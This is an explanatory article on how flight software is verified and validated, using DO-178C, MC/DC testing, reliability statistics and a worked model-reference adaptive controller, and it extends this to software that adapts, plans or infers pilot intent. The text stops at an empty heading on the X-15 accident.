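# Verification and validation of mission-critical flight software that adapts, plans and infers operator intent

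## How flight software is normally checked

Flight software is the code that runs on an aircraft's computers. It moves the control surfaces, manages the engines, draws the pilots' displays and sounds warnings. Before a new civil aircraft enters service, its manufacturer must convince a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that this code does its job and will not endanger the aircraft. Engineers call most of that work verification and validation.

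Verification means showing that software meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements and the finished system are right for the real task and its users. Engineers often use the two words interchangeably. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American professional society for aerospace engineers, distinguishes verification, which checks that the system is built right, from validation, which checks that it is the right system.

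Suppose a requirement reads "sound an alarm whenever the aircraft is less than 200 feet above the ground". A programmer writes the code, and a tester takes a simulated aircraft down through 200 feet a thousand times. The alarm sounds every time, so the software passes verification. Then an airline puts it into service, the alarm goes off on every landing, and within a week the crews are ignoring it. The software fails validation because the requirement itself is wrong, and more testing against that requirement would never have revealed the problem.

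Engineers also sort functions by the harm their failure can cause. A function is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or destroy the aircraft, and mission-critical if its failure can defeat the purpose of the flight. Many functions are both. The difference is clearest in uncrewed aircraft. AIAA gives the example of a reconnaissance drone whose owners value its pictures more than its return. Losing data is then the worst hazard, so the designers put backup equipment into recording and transmitting. If the drone loses its radio link over undefended ground, it can circle and wait for contact at the risk of running out of fuel and crashing, a response that would be unacceptable with a crew aboard.

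### One warning, from hazard to test

A low-altitude warning is simple enough to follow through the whole process. The work starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. For aeroplanes, the FAA has already answered this question in *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), its standard for equipment that alerts crews to the ground ahead or below. In the two more demanding classes of equipment, a false warning, a misleading display or an unannounced loss of the function is a "major" failure. Loss of the function on its own is "minor", probably because pilots can allow for a loss they know about. EASA's standard for helicopter terrain warnings also distinguishes false or unannounced failures from simple loss of the function.

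The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures in large aeroplanes by severity into five classes, including "major" and "minor". Each class has a limit on how often such a failure may happen and a corresponding development assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must develop the function.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, roughly | Assurance level |
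|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
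| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The worst case for the low-altitude warning is "major", so it is assigned level C.

The probabilities suit pumps and wiring, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out. It fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake already in it. For simple systems, engineers used to find design mistakes by testing everything. The FAA accepts that this fails for integrated systems, either because nobody can list all the states the system can be in or because there are too many tests to run. Developers rely instead on development assurance, which is planned, documented work at every stage to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. Level A software therefore comes with evidence that its developers completed the longest list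 of checks, rather than with a measured failure rate of one in a billion hours.

Three documents organise this work in civil aviation. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers safety assessment, which includes classifying the warning as "major". SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including validation of the requirements, which should reveal that an alarm at 200 feet will sound on every landing. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, applies once the team has assigned requirements to software. It covers planning, development and verification of the code, and lists objectives for each level.

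None of the three is law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance, though an applicant who chooses it must follow it in full. SAE International wrote ARP4754B around the rules for large aeroplanes but notes that it may also suit helicopters. Military authorities have their own airworthiness criteria and often accept risks that a civil regulator would refuse.

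Once the team learns of the landing problem, it writes a better high-level requirement for the warning. The alarm must sound when the aircraft is below a set height and either its wheels are up or it is descending faster than a set rate. Designers break this into low-level requirements, such as how often the software reads the altimeter and what it does when the altimeter signal drops out. Programmers then write code to meet these requirements. Every low-level requirement traces up to a high-level one or has a recorded reason for existing, and every piece of code traces to a requirement.

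Testers then write tests from the requirements, and don't use the code to decide what the right answers are. Some tests use normal inputs and others use faulty ones, such as a negative height or a frozen signal. The tests must cover both high-level and low-level requirements at level C, but only the high-level ones at level D.

Code can pass every test and still do something that no requirement mentions. For example, a programmer might reuse a routine from an older product that mutes the alarm for ten seconds after a power interruption. No requirement describes the muting, so no test triggers it. Engineers look for such unintended behaviour with structural coverage analysis, in which they run the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code run. They then have to explain any part that did not run. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

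When tests leave some code unexecuted, developers may not simply read that code and write a test that runs it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why. A tester who starts from the code tends to take whatever it does as correct, and cannot discover a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

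The definition of "exercised" gets stricter as the level rises. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision (a true-or-false expression that steers the program) must also come out true and false at least once each. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Hayhurst and colleagues wrote about DO-178B, the 1992 edition, but these objectives carried over, and the FAA treats the levels in the two editions as consistent.

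An ordinary low-altitude warning therefore does not require MC/DC, but the same logic would if it took the controls to pull the aircraft up and a failure could be catastrophic. The decision to pull up has three conditions: the aircraft is below the set height, the wheels are up, and the aircraft is descending fast. The software should pull up when the first condition and at least one of the other two are true.

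Two tests would satisfy the level B rule for this decision. In one the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and in the other it is high with its wheels up, with a gentle descent in both. The outcome is true once and false once. But the rate of descent never changed, so the programmer could have got that part completely wrong and both tests would still pass. MC/DC closes this hole by requiring the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

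| Test | Below set height | Wheels up | Descending fast | Should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height and have opposite outcomes. The outcomes are also opposite for tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the wheels, and for tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the rate of descent.

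Trying every combination would take eight tests, so the reduction here is small, but it grows quickly with the number of inputs. A decision with *n* independent inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logic in five pieces of level A equipment, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. With 36 inputs and 100 tests a second, trying every combination would take about 22 years, while the MC/DC minimum of 37 tests would take less than half a second.

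MC/DC saves time but can miss faults, even in the small example. If the programmer leaves out a pair of brackets, the code acts when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, *or* whenever it is descending fast at any height. All four tests in the table still give the expected answers and still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. If test 2 is replaced with a case in which the aircraft is high, wheels down and descending fast, the new set also achieves full MC/DC on the correct code, but the faulty code fails. MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the logic, but it doesn't prove the logic correct. A tester who thinks hard about the words "below a set height" is more likely to include the case that exposes the fault.

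### Adapting, planning and inferring intent

The process described so far assumes that someone can write down beforehand what the software should do, and that the software will behave in flight as it did in the laboratory. Those assumptions are harder to justify when the software can adapt, plan or infer operator intent.

The first is adaptation. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback, to reach a goal when the system or its surroundings change. The word "active" excludes the many flight computers that pick their control settings from a stored table according to airspeed and temperature. Their behaviour changes in flight, but engineers worked out every entry in advance. An adaptive controller repeatedly measures how the aircraft is responding and adjusts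 its own settings, so an engineer needs to know its history to predict what it will do next.

Engineers may train a neural network, a mathematical model with adjustable numerical weights, on recorded data and then fix the weights permanently before the software is approved. This frozen model may be very hard to understand, but testers examine the same version that flies, and on suitable hardware it always gives the same output for the same input. The first aviation certification efforts for machine learning concentrate on frozen models, according to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news service. The term "adaptive" is best reserved for software that keeps changing in operation, whether continuously or at intervals.

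A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, whereas older software follows a fixed procedure. AIAA describes a common layered arrangement in which mission-level software chooses goals and the order of activities, a lower layer turns them into a path, and a control layer at the bottom keeps the aircraft on that path. Some planners only advise, but others have the authority to act on their own plans, so the aircraft can follow a mistaken plan without a pilot deciding to.

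Intent inference means using an operator's actions and the situation to estimate what the operator is trying to do. People in a cockpit do this for one another all the time. An associate system is an assistant that tries to track the crew's goals in the same way and takes some initiative in serving them.

An imaginary military helicopter can illustrate software that adapts, plans and infers intent. It has two pilots and a software assistant that holds the route, and it is flying low along a valley to collect casualties. A receiver warns of a hostile radar. The pilot at the controls banks hard and drops behind a ridge, and neither pilot has time to type anything. From the radar warning and the movement of the controls, the assistant infers that the crew is evading a threat, though the pilot could instead have been avoiding a power line or turning for home. The planner searches for a new route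 that keeps high ground between the helicopter and the radar, still reaches the casualties and leaves enough fuel to get back. At the same time, the assistant brings the threat map forward on the displays and moves other pages out of the way.

The three abilities are in separate parts of this helicopter's software. Engineers trained the intent model on recorded flights and then froze it. The planner is conventional search code, though it can produce routes that no engineer has reviewed. Only the lower-level flight control software adapts in the air, retuning itself if damage changes how the helicopter responds.

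The assistant is mission-critical because a bad plan could abandon the casualties. It can also be safety-critical. If the pilot is dodging a power line but the assistant mistakes this for evading a threat and covers the obstacle map with the threat map, the crew loses the map it needs even though no component has failed. The ordinary process would still begin with a requirement, perhaps "when the crew is evading a threat, show the threat map within one second". A tester can easily time the display, but also has to know what the pilots were trying to do to check whether the map appeared when it should.

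## Why the usual evidence falls short

Everything in the ordinary process depends on the premise that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Wilkinson and colleagues identify this as the general idea behind safety assurance. The low-altitude warning fits it well, but the casualty helicopter doesn't, and each of the helicopter's abilities causes a different problem.

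### Where the premise fails

Nobody can write a complete requirement for "do what the crew wants". A team could write a narrower one, such as "when the radar warning is on and the bank angle exceeds 45 degrees, treat the crew as evading a threat". A tester can check that rule, but a pilot who banks that steeply to avoid a power line while the warning is on also satisfies it. The team could add exceptions for nearby wires, birds and a pilot turning for home in a hurry, but the list would never be complete, because the same control movements can come from different intentions.

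Teams often train a model on recorded flights instead, so part of the requirement is in the data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour of such a model emerges from training, without the usual "shall" statements. They also note that people cannot interpret the individual weights well enough to trace them to requirements. Someone also has to label each recording with what the pilot was trying to do.

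Code coverage loses most of its value for a neural network because it counts branches, which largely determine how ordinary code behaves, while a network's behaviour is determined by its weights. A simple network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, passes each sum through a smooth curve and repeats this for the next layer. The program is a short loop with hardly any branches, and Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. If an engineer replaced all the trained weights with random numbers, the answers would be useless but coverage would still be 100%.

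A planner can produce too many routes for engineers to list and approve in advance. If a route has ten legs and the planner chooses one of eight headings for each, there are about 1.07 billion possible routes. With twenty legs, a computer checking 100 routes a second would need some 365 million years to check them all, even for a single starting point and a single position of the hostile radar. Engineers can still require every route to leave enough fuel to get home. Wilkinson and colleagues note that planners built on adaptive methods typically work offline, where a person can check the plan before anyone acts on it. In flight, there may not be time for a person to check it.

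An adaptive flight controller can keep changing after it is tested. It might, for example, adjust a gain, which sets how far a control surface moves for a given error. If the gain is 1.0 in the laboratory and 1.7 after a bird strike, the laboratory results no longer describe the controller in flight. Testers cannot try every gain, because even a narrow range contains infinitely many values. They also may not know what result to expect from a test, because the right output depends on what the controller has already learned.

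### Unintended behaviour

An aircraft function can fail by stopping, by working incorrectly, or by doing something nobody asked for. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts unintended behavior among the failures that are often more serious than simple loss of the function. In ordinary software, structural coverage can expose this behavior when it has its own lines of code.

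A neural network can behave in unintended ways without any separate code for that behaviour. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a system that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's shared computers from their electrical properties, using coloured lights as the example. Mistaking one colour for another has no safety effect, but if the system mistakes some other device for a light and starts to drive it, the result could be a fire, which their safety assessment classes as catastrophic. The network would make this error using the same arithmetic that correctly identifies a green light. They therefore add a second network that tries to reconstruct each set of measurements, and they treat the device as unfamiliar if the reconstruction error is large.

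Luettig and colleagues also apply the Overarching Properties, three broad conditions that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA as a basis for new kinds of evidence. "Intent" means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want. "Correctness" means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that any part of the implementation not needed for the defined behaviour has no unacceptable impact. The alarm that sounds on every landing fails on intent, and the muting routine fails on innocuity.

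The failure in which the helicopter's software covers the obstacle map is harder to classify as a verification or validation problem. If the requirement is "when the crew is evading a threat, show the threat map", the software violated it, because the crew was avoiding a wire. If the requirement is instead the rule about radar warnings and bank angle, the software met it and the requirement is wrong. The pilots lose the obstacle map in both cases, so a team that writes only the second kind of requirement can improve its verification results without making the helicopter any safer.

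Engineers can bound the unintended behaviour of some frozen networks. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge by Goodrich and Barron Associates, in which a small network replaced a very large table for converting sensor readings into fuel levels. The developers trained the network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, checked it on separate data, and showed mathematically that its output stayed within acceptable bounds between the test points. That is good evidence, but the developers had a model that could supply the right fuel level for any set of readings, and no comparable model exists for what a pilot wants.

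### The FAA study, objective by objective

In the first phase of the FAA study, NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed more than 200 sources on machine learning and adaptive control, settled the terminology and listed safety concerns. In the second phase, Honeywell, an avionics manufacturer, examined how far DO-178B and DO-178C could cover adaptive software. Its engineers soon decided that adaptive systems varied too much for one general answer, so they worked through the standards' objectives for a single example.

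The example is a flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with an expected response and updates its own settings. It applies the new settings only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command or a detected failure. For safety, Honeywell required from the outset that the settings stay within ranges that guarantee stability and that the control error shrink almost to zero. The team left out programs that rewrite themselves or evolve by random mutation because they seemed extremely hard to model. It also left out frozen networks and stored tables of settings.

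An appendix then takes the DO-178C objectives in groups and asks whether each is harder to meet for this controller.

| What the objectives ask for | Effect of adaptation | Evidence the study proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Code follows coding standards; programs sharing a computer stay separate; the team explains unexpected test results | Probably none | As before |
| Requirements break down into code with nothing lost or added | Harder, because behaviour depends on operating history | Mathematical models and proofs that carry system properties down to the code |
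| The software stays within its time and memory limits | Harder, because the worst case depends on what it has learned | Analysis, plus monitors for resource use |
| Tests cover normal and abnormal conditions, with known correct results | Testing alone is probably inadequate | Formal analysis to generate cases and expected results; large numbers of randomised simulations |
| Tests exercise the structure of the code | Achievable, but insufficient | No known measure for the range of learned settings |

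Most of the objectives still apply, and the main change is in the evidence for meeting them. Other work moves up to the system level, before anyone writes software requirements. There the team must show that adaptation is stable and converges, and that both hold in flight. It must also ensure that the adaptive part takes control only when appropriate, that switching it on or off doesn't jolt the aircraft, and that it doesn't learn from sensor noise. Engineers can sometimes prove stability mathematically, then use the software process to check that the code preserves what they proved.

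Testers of ordinary software divide inputs into groups that the software should handle alike, such as all heights between 0 and 200 feet, and test a few values from each. Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no equivalent way to divide up everything a controller might learn. They also had no measure, comparable to structural coverage, of how much of this range the tests had explored.

The team thought the existing rules needed no major change, provided regulators gave more credit for analysis and less for testing. This fairly optimistic conclusion is plausible for a flight controller, because stability has a mathematical definition, but the evidence for it is limited. The appendix is a reasoned assessment of one hypothetical controller, which the team ran out of resources to finish, and some objectives have no verdict. The team recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system. The method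 also has little to offer for intent inference, where the hard part is finding a property worth proving.

### How far testing alone can go

An alternative is to run the software for a very long time and count failures. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a failure-free test is the one that makes this probability 5%. This gives λn ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

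| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure makes matters worse. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, even before anyone tries to repair the software.

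The bottom row is the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours. Rushby derives this figure from the life of a fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of the hundred should occur in the life of the fleet, each failure can occur only about once in a billion hours.

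*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known statement of the problem. They consider a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than the bottom row. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examine two apparent shortcuts.

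One shortcut is to fix bugs as testing finds them and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would reach the target once 23 bugs had been removed, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The remaining bugs cause failures so rarely that even a good forecasting model saves very little testing.

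The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nor can anyone test whether very reliable versions fail independently, because joint failures that occur once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing.

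Adaptive software makes the calculation harder still. Butler and Finelli assume a constant probability of failure and say that otherwise testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission. There is no obvious reason to expect a constant failure rate from a controller that retunes itself in flight.

Planners run less often than flight controls, so they need fewer test cases for each hour of operation. At one decision an hour and a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 32 years of testing, or 12 days on 1,000 computers. But they warn that software with more time between decisions usually needs more time for each one, and that somebody must still judge every answer. The test cases must also match the mix of conditions in real missions, because an hour of clear weather with no radar counts toward the total but adds almost no confidence in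 the replanning.

Cheap computing has since changed the problem. Littlewood and Strigini, two software reliability researchers in London, accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that engineers can now simulate very long periods of testing. This shifts more of the doubt to the simulator and to the oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct. They also reject the fixed limits on testing that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How far testing can go depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Ashmore, writing from a British defence laboratory, takes a similar position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

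### Prior evidence and the argument from design

Aircraft makers know a great deal about their software before the first test hour, so they don't have to approve it on the strength of 340,000 years of testing alone. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) work out how much this knowledge helps, using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees *t* hours without failure should give even odds on another *t* hours without failure. For that observer, after 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 9,000 more is one in ten. An observer who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must believe before testing that the software can run for close to a million hours without failure.

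A developer's past record is weak evidence for such a belief. If a method has produced *n* successful systems and no failures, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. Even these figures hold only if the next project resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a team building its first intent model.

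A better reply changes the claim. Instead of arguing that the software fails extremely rarely, engineers can argue that it probably contains no faults at all. Let *p* be the probability that it is fault-free, and let *q* be the chance of failure on each use if it isn't. The probability of surviving *n* uses is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The last term shrinks as the number of uses grows, but the total never falls below *p*. If engineers are justifiably 99% confident that the software is fault-free, they can be at least 99% confident that it will run without failure for the life of the fleet. Failure-free operation helps to address the remaining 1% of doubt, at least for the early years. Rushby uses this to explain why level A requires more checks for correctness but no measured failure rate. Each check can raise the probability that no fault remains.

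This seems to me the strongest defence of the ordinary process, but software is fault-free only relative to a specification. Engineers can apply the argument to the code that runs a neural network, since they can specify the multiplications exactly, but not to the whole assistant until someone has specified the right inference for every situation.

Experience with earlier software is also harder to apply to new systems than it seems. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed a passenger crash on a software error. He attributed this record partly to factors outside the standards, such as experienced companies, careful accident investigation and designs that change slowly. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 weaken that record, because flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified.

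Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should choose a design with its eventual proof in mind. Formal methods are manageable only if the design suits them, and reliability calculations only if few components interact, in simple ways. In the helicopter, designers could let the intent model rearrange the displays but give it no way to remove the obstacle map. They would then need to prove something about a small piece of display code, without having to prove anything about the pilot's intent. This argument works for that one hazard but doesn't establish that the assistant is useful to the crew.

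A proof applies only to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof should add.

### What a software change does to the count

Suppose the assistant has flown 100,000 hours without failure, and its developers then correct a minor display fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by an unlimited amount. Engineers can't be confident that the new version is even as reliable as the old one unless they are confident that the fix added no fault. If testing is their only evidence, they effectively have to start counting failure-free hours from zero again. In practice, they can analyse which parts the change affects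 and keep some credit for the rest.

Retraining a neural network makes that analysis much harder because it can change every weight at once. If 100 helicopters flew round the clock with a model that the developers replaced every month, each version would accumulate about 73,000 hours. Even with no failures, testing alone could show only that a version fails less than about once in 24,000 hours.

An adaptive controller's count of hours does not necessarily reset every time it learns something. Its code stays the same, and Honeywell's example would always respond identically given the same inputs and learned settings. Engineers can therefore treat the learned settings as part of the situation under test, like airspeed or weight. The hours still count, but mainly as evidence about the settings that occurred during them. For example, ten thousand hours in undamaged aircraft are weak evidence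 about a controller that has just adapted to a missing piece of wing.

### What the Air Force predicted

The US Air Force anticipated much of this. In the early 2000s its research laboratory sponsored a programme, led by Lockheed Martin, on the verification and validation of intelligent and adaptive control systems. In *Validation & Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems*, Tallant, Bose and colleagues (2005) described the plan and some early results. They predicted that autonomy would bring unconventional requirements, system architectures, algorithms and hardware that would strain existing flight certification methods. They also expected the cost and speed of verification to determine which advanced systems entered service.

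The prediction about requirements has held up best. A decade later, Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the main problem in assuring adaptive software was writing correct and complete requirements. The prediction about algorithms also proved right. Nguyen was still listing certification gaps for NASA in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (2018), thirteen years after the Air Force paper. Hardware also causes problems, though perhaps fewer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on much smaller ones in the aircraft, where the results can differ slightly.

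Architecture contributes to the problem but is also part of the remedy. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a later presentation from the same Air Force laboratory, Jon Hoffman's group treats exhaustive testing of complex autonomous software as impossible in practice and too expensive. The group instead proposes formal analysis throughout the design, along with structured safety arguments and run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor can step in during flight.

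The prediction about cost is harder to judge. Adaptive control had not entered civil aviation by 2016, which fits the prediction, but Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing was already using it in production of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guidance kit for bombs. A bomb carries no crew and flies only once, so the consequences of failure may have mattered more, and the cost of verification less, than Tallant and colleagues expected.

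## Checking software that adapts its control of the aircraft

Flight control software compares what the pilot asked for with what the aircraft is doing, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. A gain that moves the surfaces far enough at low speed moves them too far at high speed, because faster air pushes harder on them. One set of gains therefore rarely suits a whole flight.

The usual method is gain scheduling, in which the computer looks up its gains in a table that engineers worked out in advance. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that because the gains are constant at each entry, engineers can check each one by simulation, flight test and well-established calculations. These calculations include the gain margin, which is how much the strength of the whole control loop could change before the aircraft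 became unstable, and the phase margin, which is how much lag could be added to the loop before the same happened, expressed as an angle.

A table covers only the conditions its designers anticipated, and they cannot write an entry for every part of every surface that a bird or a missile could remove. An adaptive controller, like the one in the casualty helicopter, keeps the same structure but adjusts its own parameters in flight. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, recommends adaptive control only where nobody can predict the aircraft's behaviour. It notes that engineers sometimes propose learning for jobs that gain scheduling would do better.

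### One parameter, worked through

In model-reference adaptive control, the software contains a reference model, which is a small calculation of how a healthy aircraft would respond to the pilot's command. The software subtracts the measured response from the model's response to get a tracking error, and uses that error to update its parameters. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, describe a controller of this kind that NASA flew on an F/A-18 fighter. In its simplest version the roll axis has a single adaptive parameter, so the mathematics is short. With the constants tidied up, it looks like this:

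| Part | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *b*(*u* − *θx*) | *x* is the roll rate and *u* the controller's command; *θ* is an unknown number that represents the damage |
| Reference model | d*x*ₘ/d*t* = −*ax*ₘ + *br* | *r* is the pilot's command and *x*ₘ the roll rate the pilot should get |
| Control law | *u* = *r* + *kx* | *k* is the software's current estimate of *θ* |
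| Update rule | d*k*/d*t* = *γex* | *e* = *x*ₘ − *x* is the tracking error and *γ* the learning rate |

The constants *a*, *b* and *γ* are positive. If *k* equals *θ*, the control law exactly cancels the effect of the damage and the aircraft behaves like the reference model.

Suppose *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the damage makes *θ* = −1, which halves the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling. The pilot commands *r* = 20. An undamaged aircraft would settle at a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, but the damaged one settles at 20. The tracking error is −10, so the update rule lowers *k* from zero. The control law then subtracts some of the roll rate from the command, the roll slows, and *k* keeps falling until it reaches −1 and the error is zero.

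That account makes success plausible, but engineers want to know that *k* cannot run away. Subtracting the aircraft's equation from the reference model's gives

d*e*/d*t* = −*ae* − *b*(*k* − *θ*)*x*.

The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and that the designer can show never grows. Here it combines the tracking error with the error in the estimate:

*V* = ½*e*² + (*b*/2*γ*)(*k* − *θ*)².

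Differentiating *V*, and substituting the error equation and the update rule, gives

d*V*/d*t* = −*ae*² − *b*(*k* − *θ*)*xe* + *b*(*k* − *θ*)*ex* = −*ae*².

The two terms that contain the unknown *θ* cancel, which is why that update rule was chosen. Since *V* never rises, the tracking error and the parameter error both stay within limits set by the starting value of *V*. *V* falls at the rate *ae*² but cannot drop below zero, so the tracking error *e* cannot stay large forever. Because a bounded *e* also cannot change abruptly, it must go to zero.

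This result is strong for its length because it holds for any constant *θ*, including values caused by damage that nobody anticipated. But it doesn't show that *k* ever reaches *θ*, and it gives no time limit. Jacklin considers the missing time limit important because a controller that learns too slowly may be useless to a pilot who has only seconds to react.

The proof also limits the tracking error. If damage occurs while the tracking is perfect, *V* jumps to *bθ*²/2*γ*, and the tracking error can never exceed |*θ*|√(*b*/*γ*). In the example, that limit is 10 degrees per second when the learning rate *γ* is 0.01, and 1 degree per second when *γ* is 1. If this limit were the only consideration, a designer should make the learning rate as high as the computer allows.

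### What the proof leaves out

The equations assume that each command takes effect instantly, but an aircraft's sensors, computers and hydraulic actuators all add delay. For small disturbances around a steady roll, and with the numbers above, the example stays stable only if the delay is shorter than (2/√*K*) × arctan(1/√*K*), where *K* = *γx*².

| Learning rate *γ* | Largest tracking error after the damage, by the proof | Delay tolerated at 10 degrees per second | Delay tolerated at 20 degrees per second |
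|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 degrees per second | 1.6 s | 0.46 s |
| 0.1 | 3.2 degrees per second | 0.19 s | 0.05 s |
| 1 | 1 degree per second | 0.02 s | 0.005 s |

Faster learning improves the guaranteed tracking but greatly reduces the tolerance for delay. The columns for the two roll rates show a problem that is perhaps more worrying for a tester: doubling the roll rate cuts the tolerable delay by a factor of three to four with no change to the software. A controller that passes with gentle stick movements may therefore become unstable with brisk ones. Hanson and colleagues addressed this in a more complex version of their controller by dividing the update by a number that grows with the aircraft's motion.

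The proof also assumes that the aircraft receives whatever *u* the software calculates, but actuators can move a control surface only so far and so fast. When Hanson and colleagues tried their simplest controller in a simulator, it coped very well with damage of the kind its parameter could represent, but badly with other damage or rapid stick movements. In those cases, no value of the parameter could remove all the tracking error, so the update rule kept changing the parameter until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. The team added a term to the update rule that damps the parameter to limit this over-adaptation.

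The single number *θ* is a simplification, because real airframes bend, and a control system that makes strong corrections can shake the structure at its natural frequencies. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that an early version of the controller for NASA's F-15 fighter easily handled simulated failures because its gains were very high, but that those gains left too little protection against structural vibration. Once the team lowered the gains, resistance to failures was much harder to achieve.

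The software may also fail to learn the right parameters if the aircraft's motion varies too little. If the aircraft isn't rolling, *x* is zero and *k* doesn't change, however wrong it is. Suppose the control law also has an adjustable constant *s*, so that *u* = *r* + *kx* + *s*. At a steady 10 degrees per second, the damaged aircraft needs a correction of −10. The correct values are *k* = −1 and *s* = 0, but *k* = 0 and *s* = −10 give the same correction, so there is no tracking error. If the pilot then rolls the other way at the same rate, the correction should be +10, but the wrong values still give −10.

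Sensor noise makes this worse. Jacklin explains that once the control is nearly right, its changes become tiny, and the software may start fitting its parameters to the relation between those changes and the noise. Engineers can inject small deliberate movements to keep the data informative, though this makes the flight somewhat less smooth. They can also switch off learning when the error is small. Jacklin considers both remedies hard to verify mathematically but fairly easy to try in simulation. NASA chose to ignore small errors on the F-15, which had unforeseen consequences.

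### The X-15 accident

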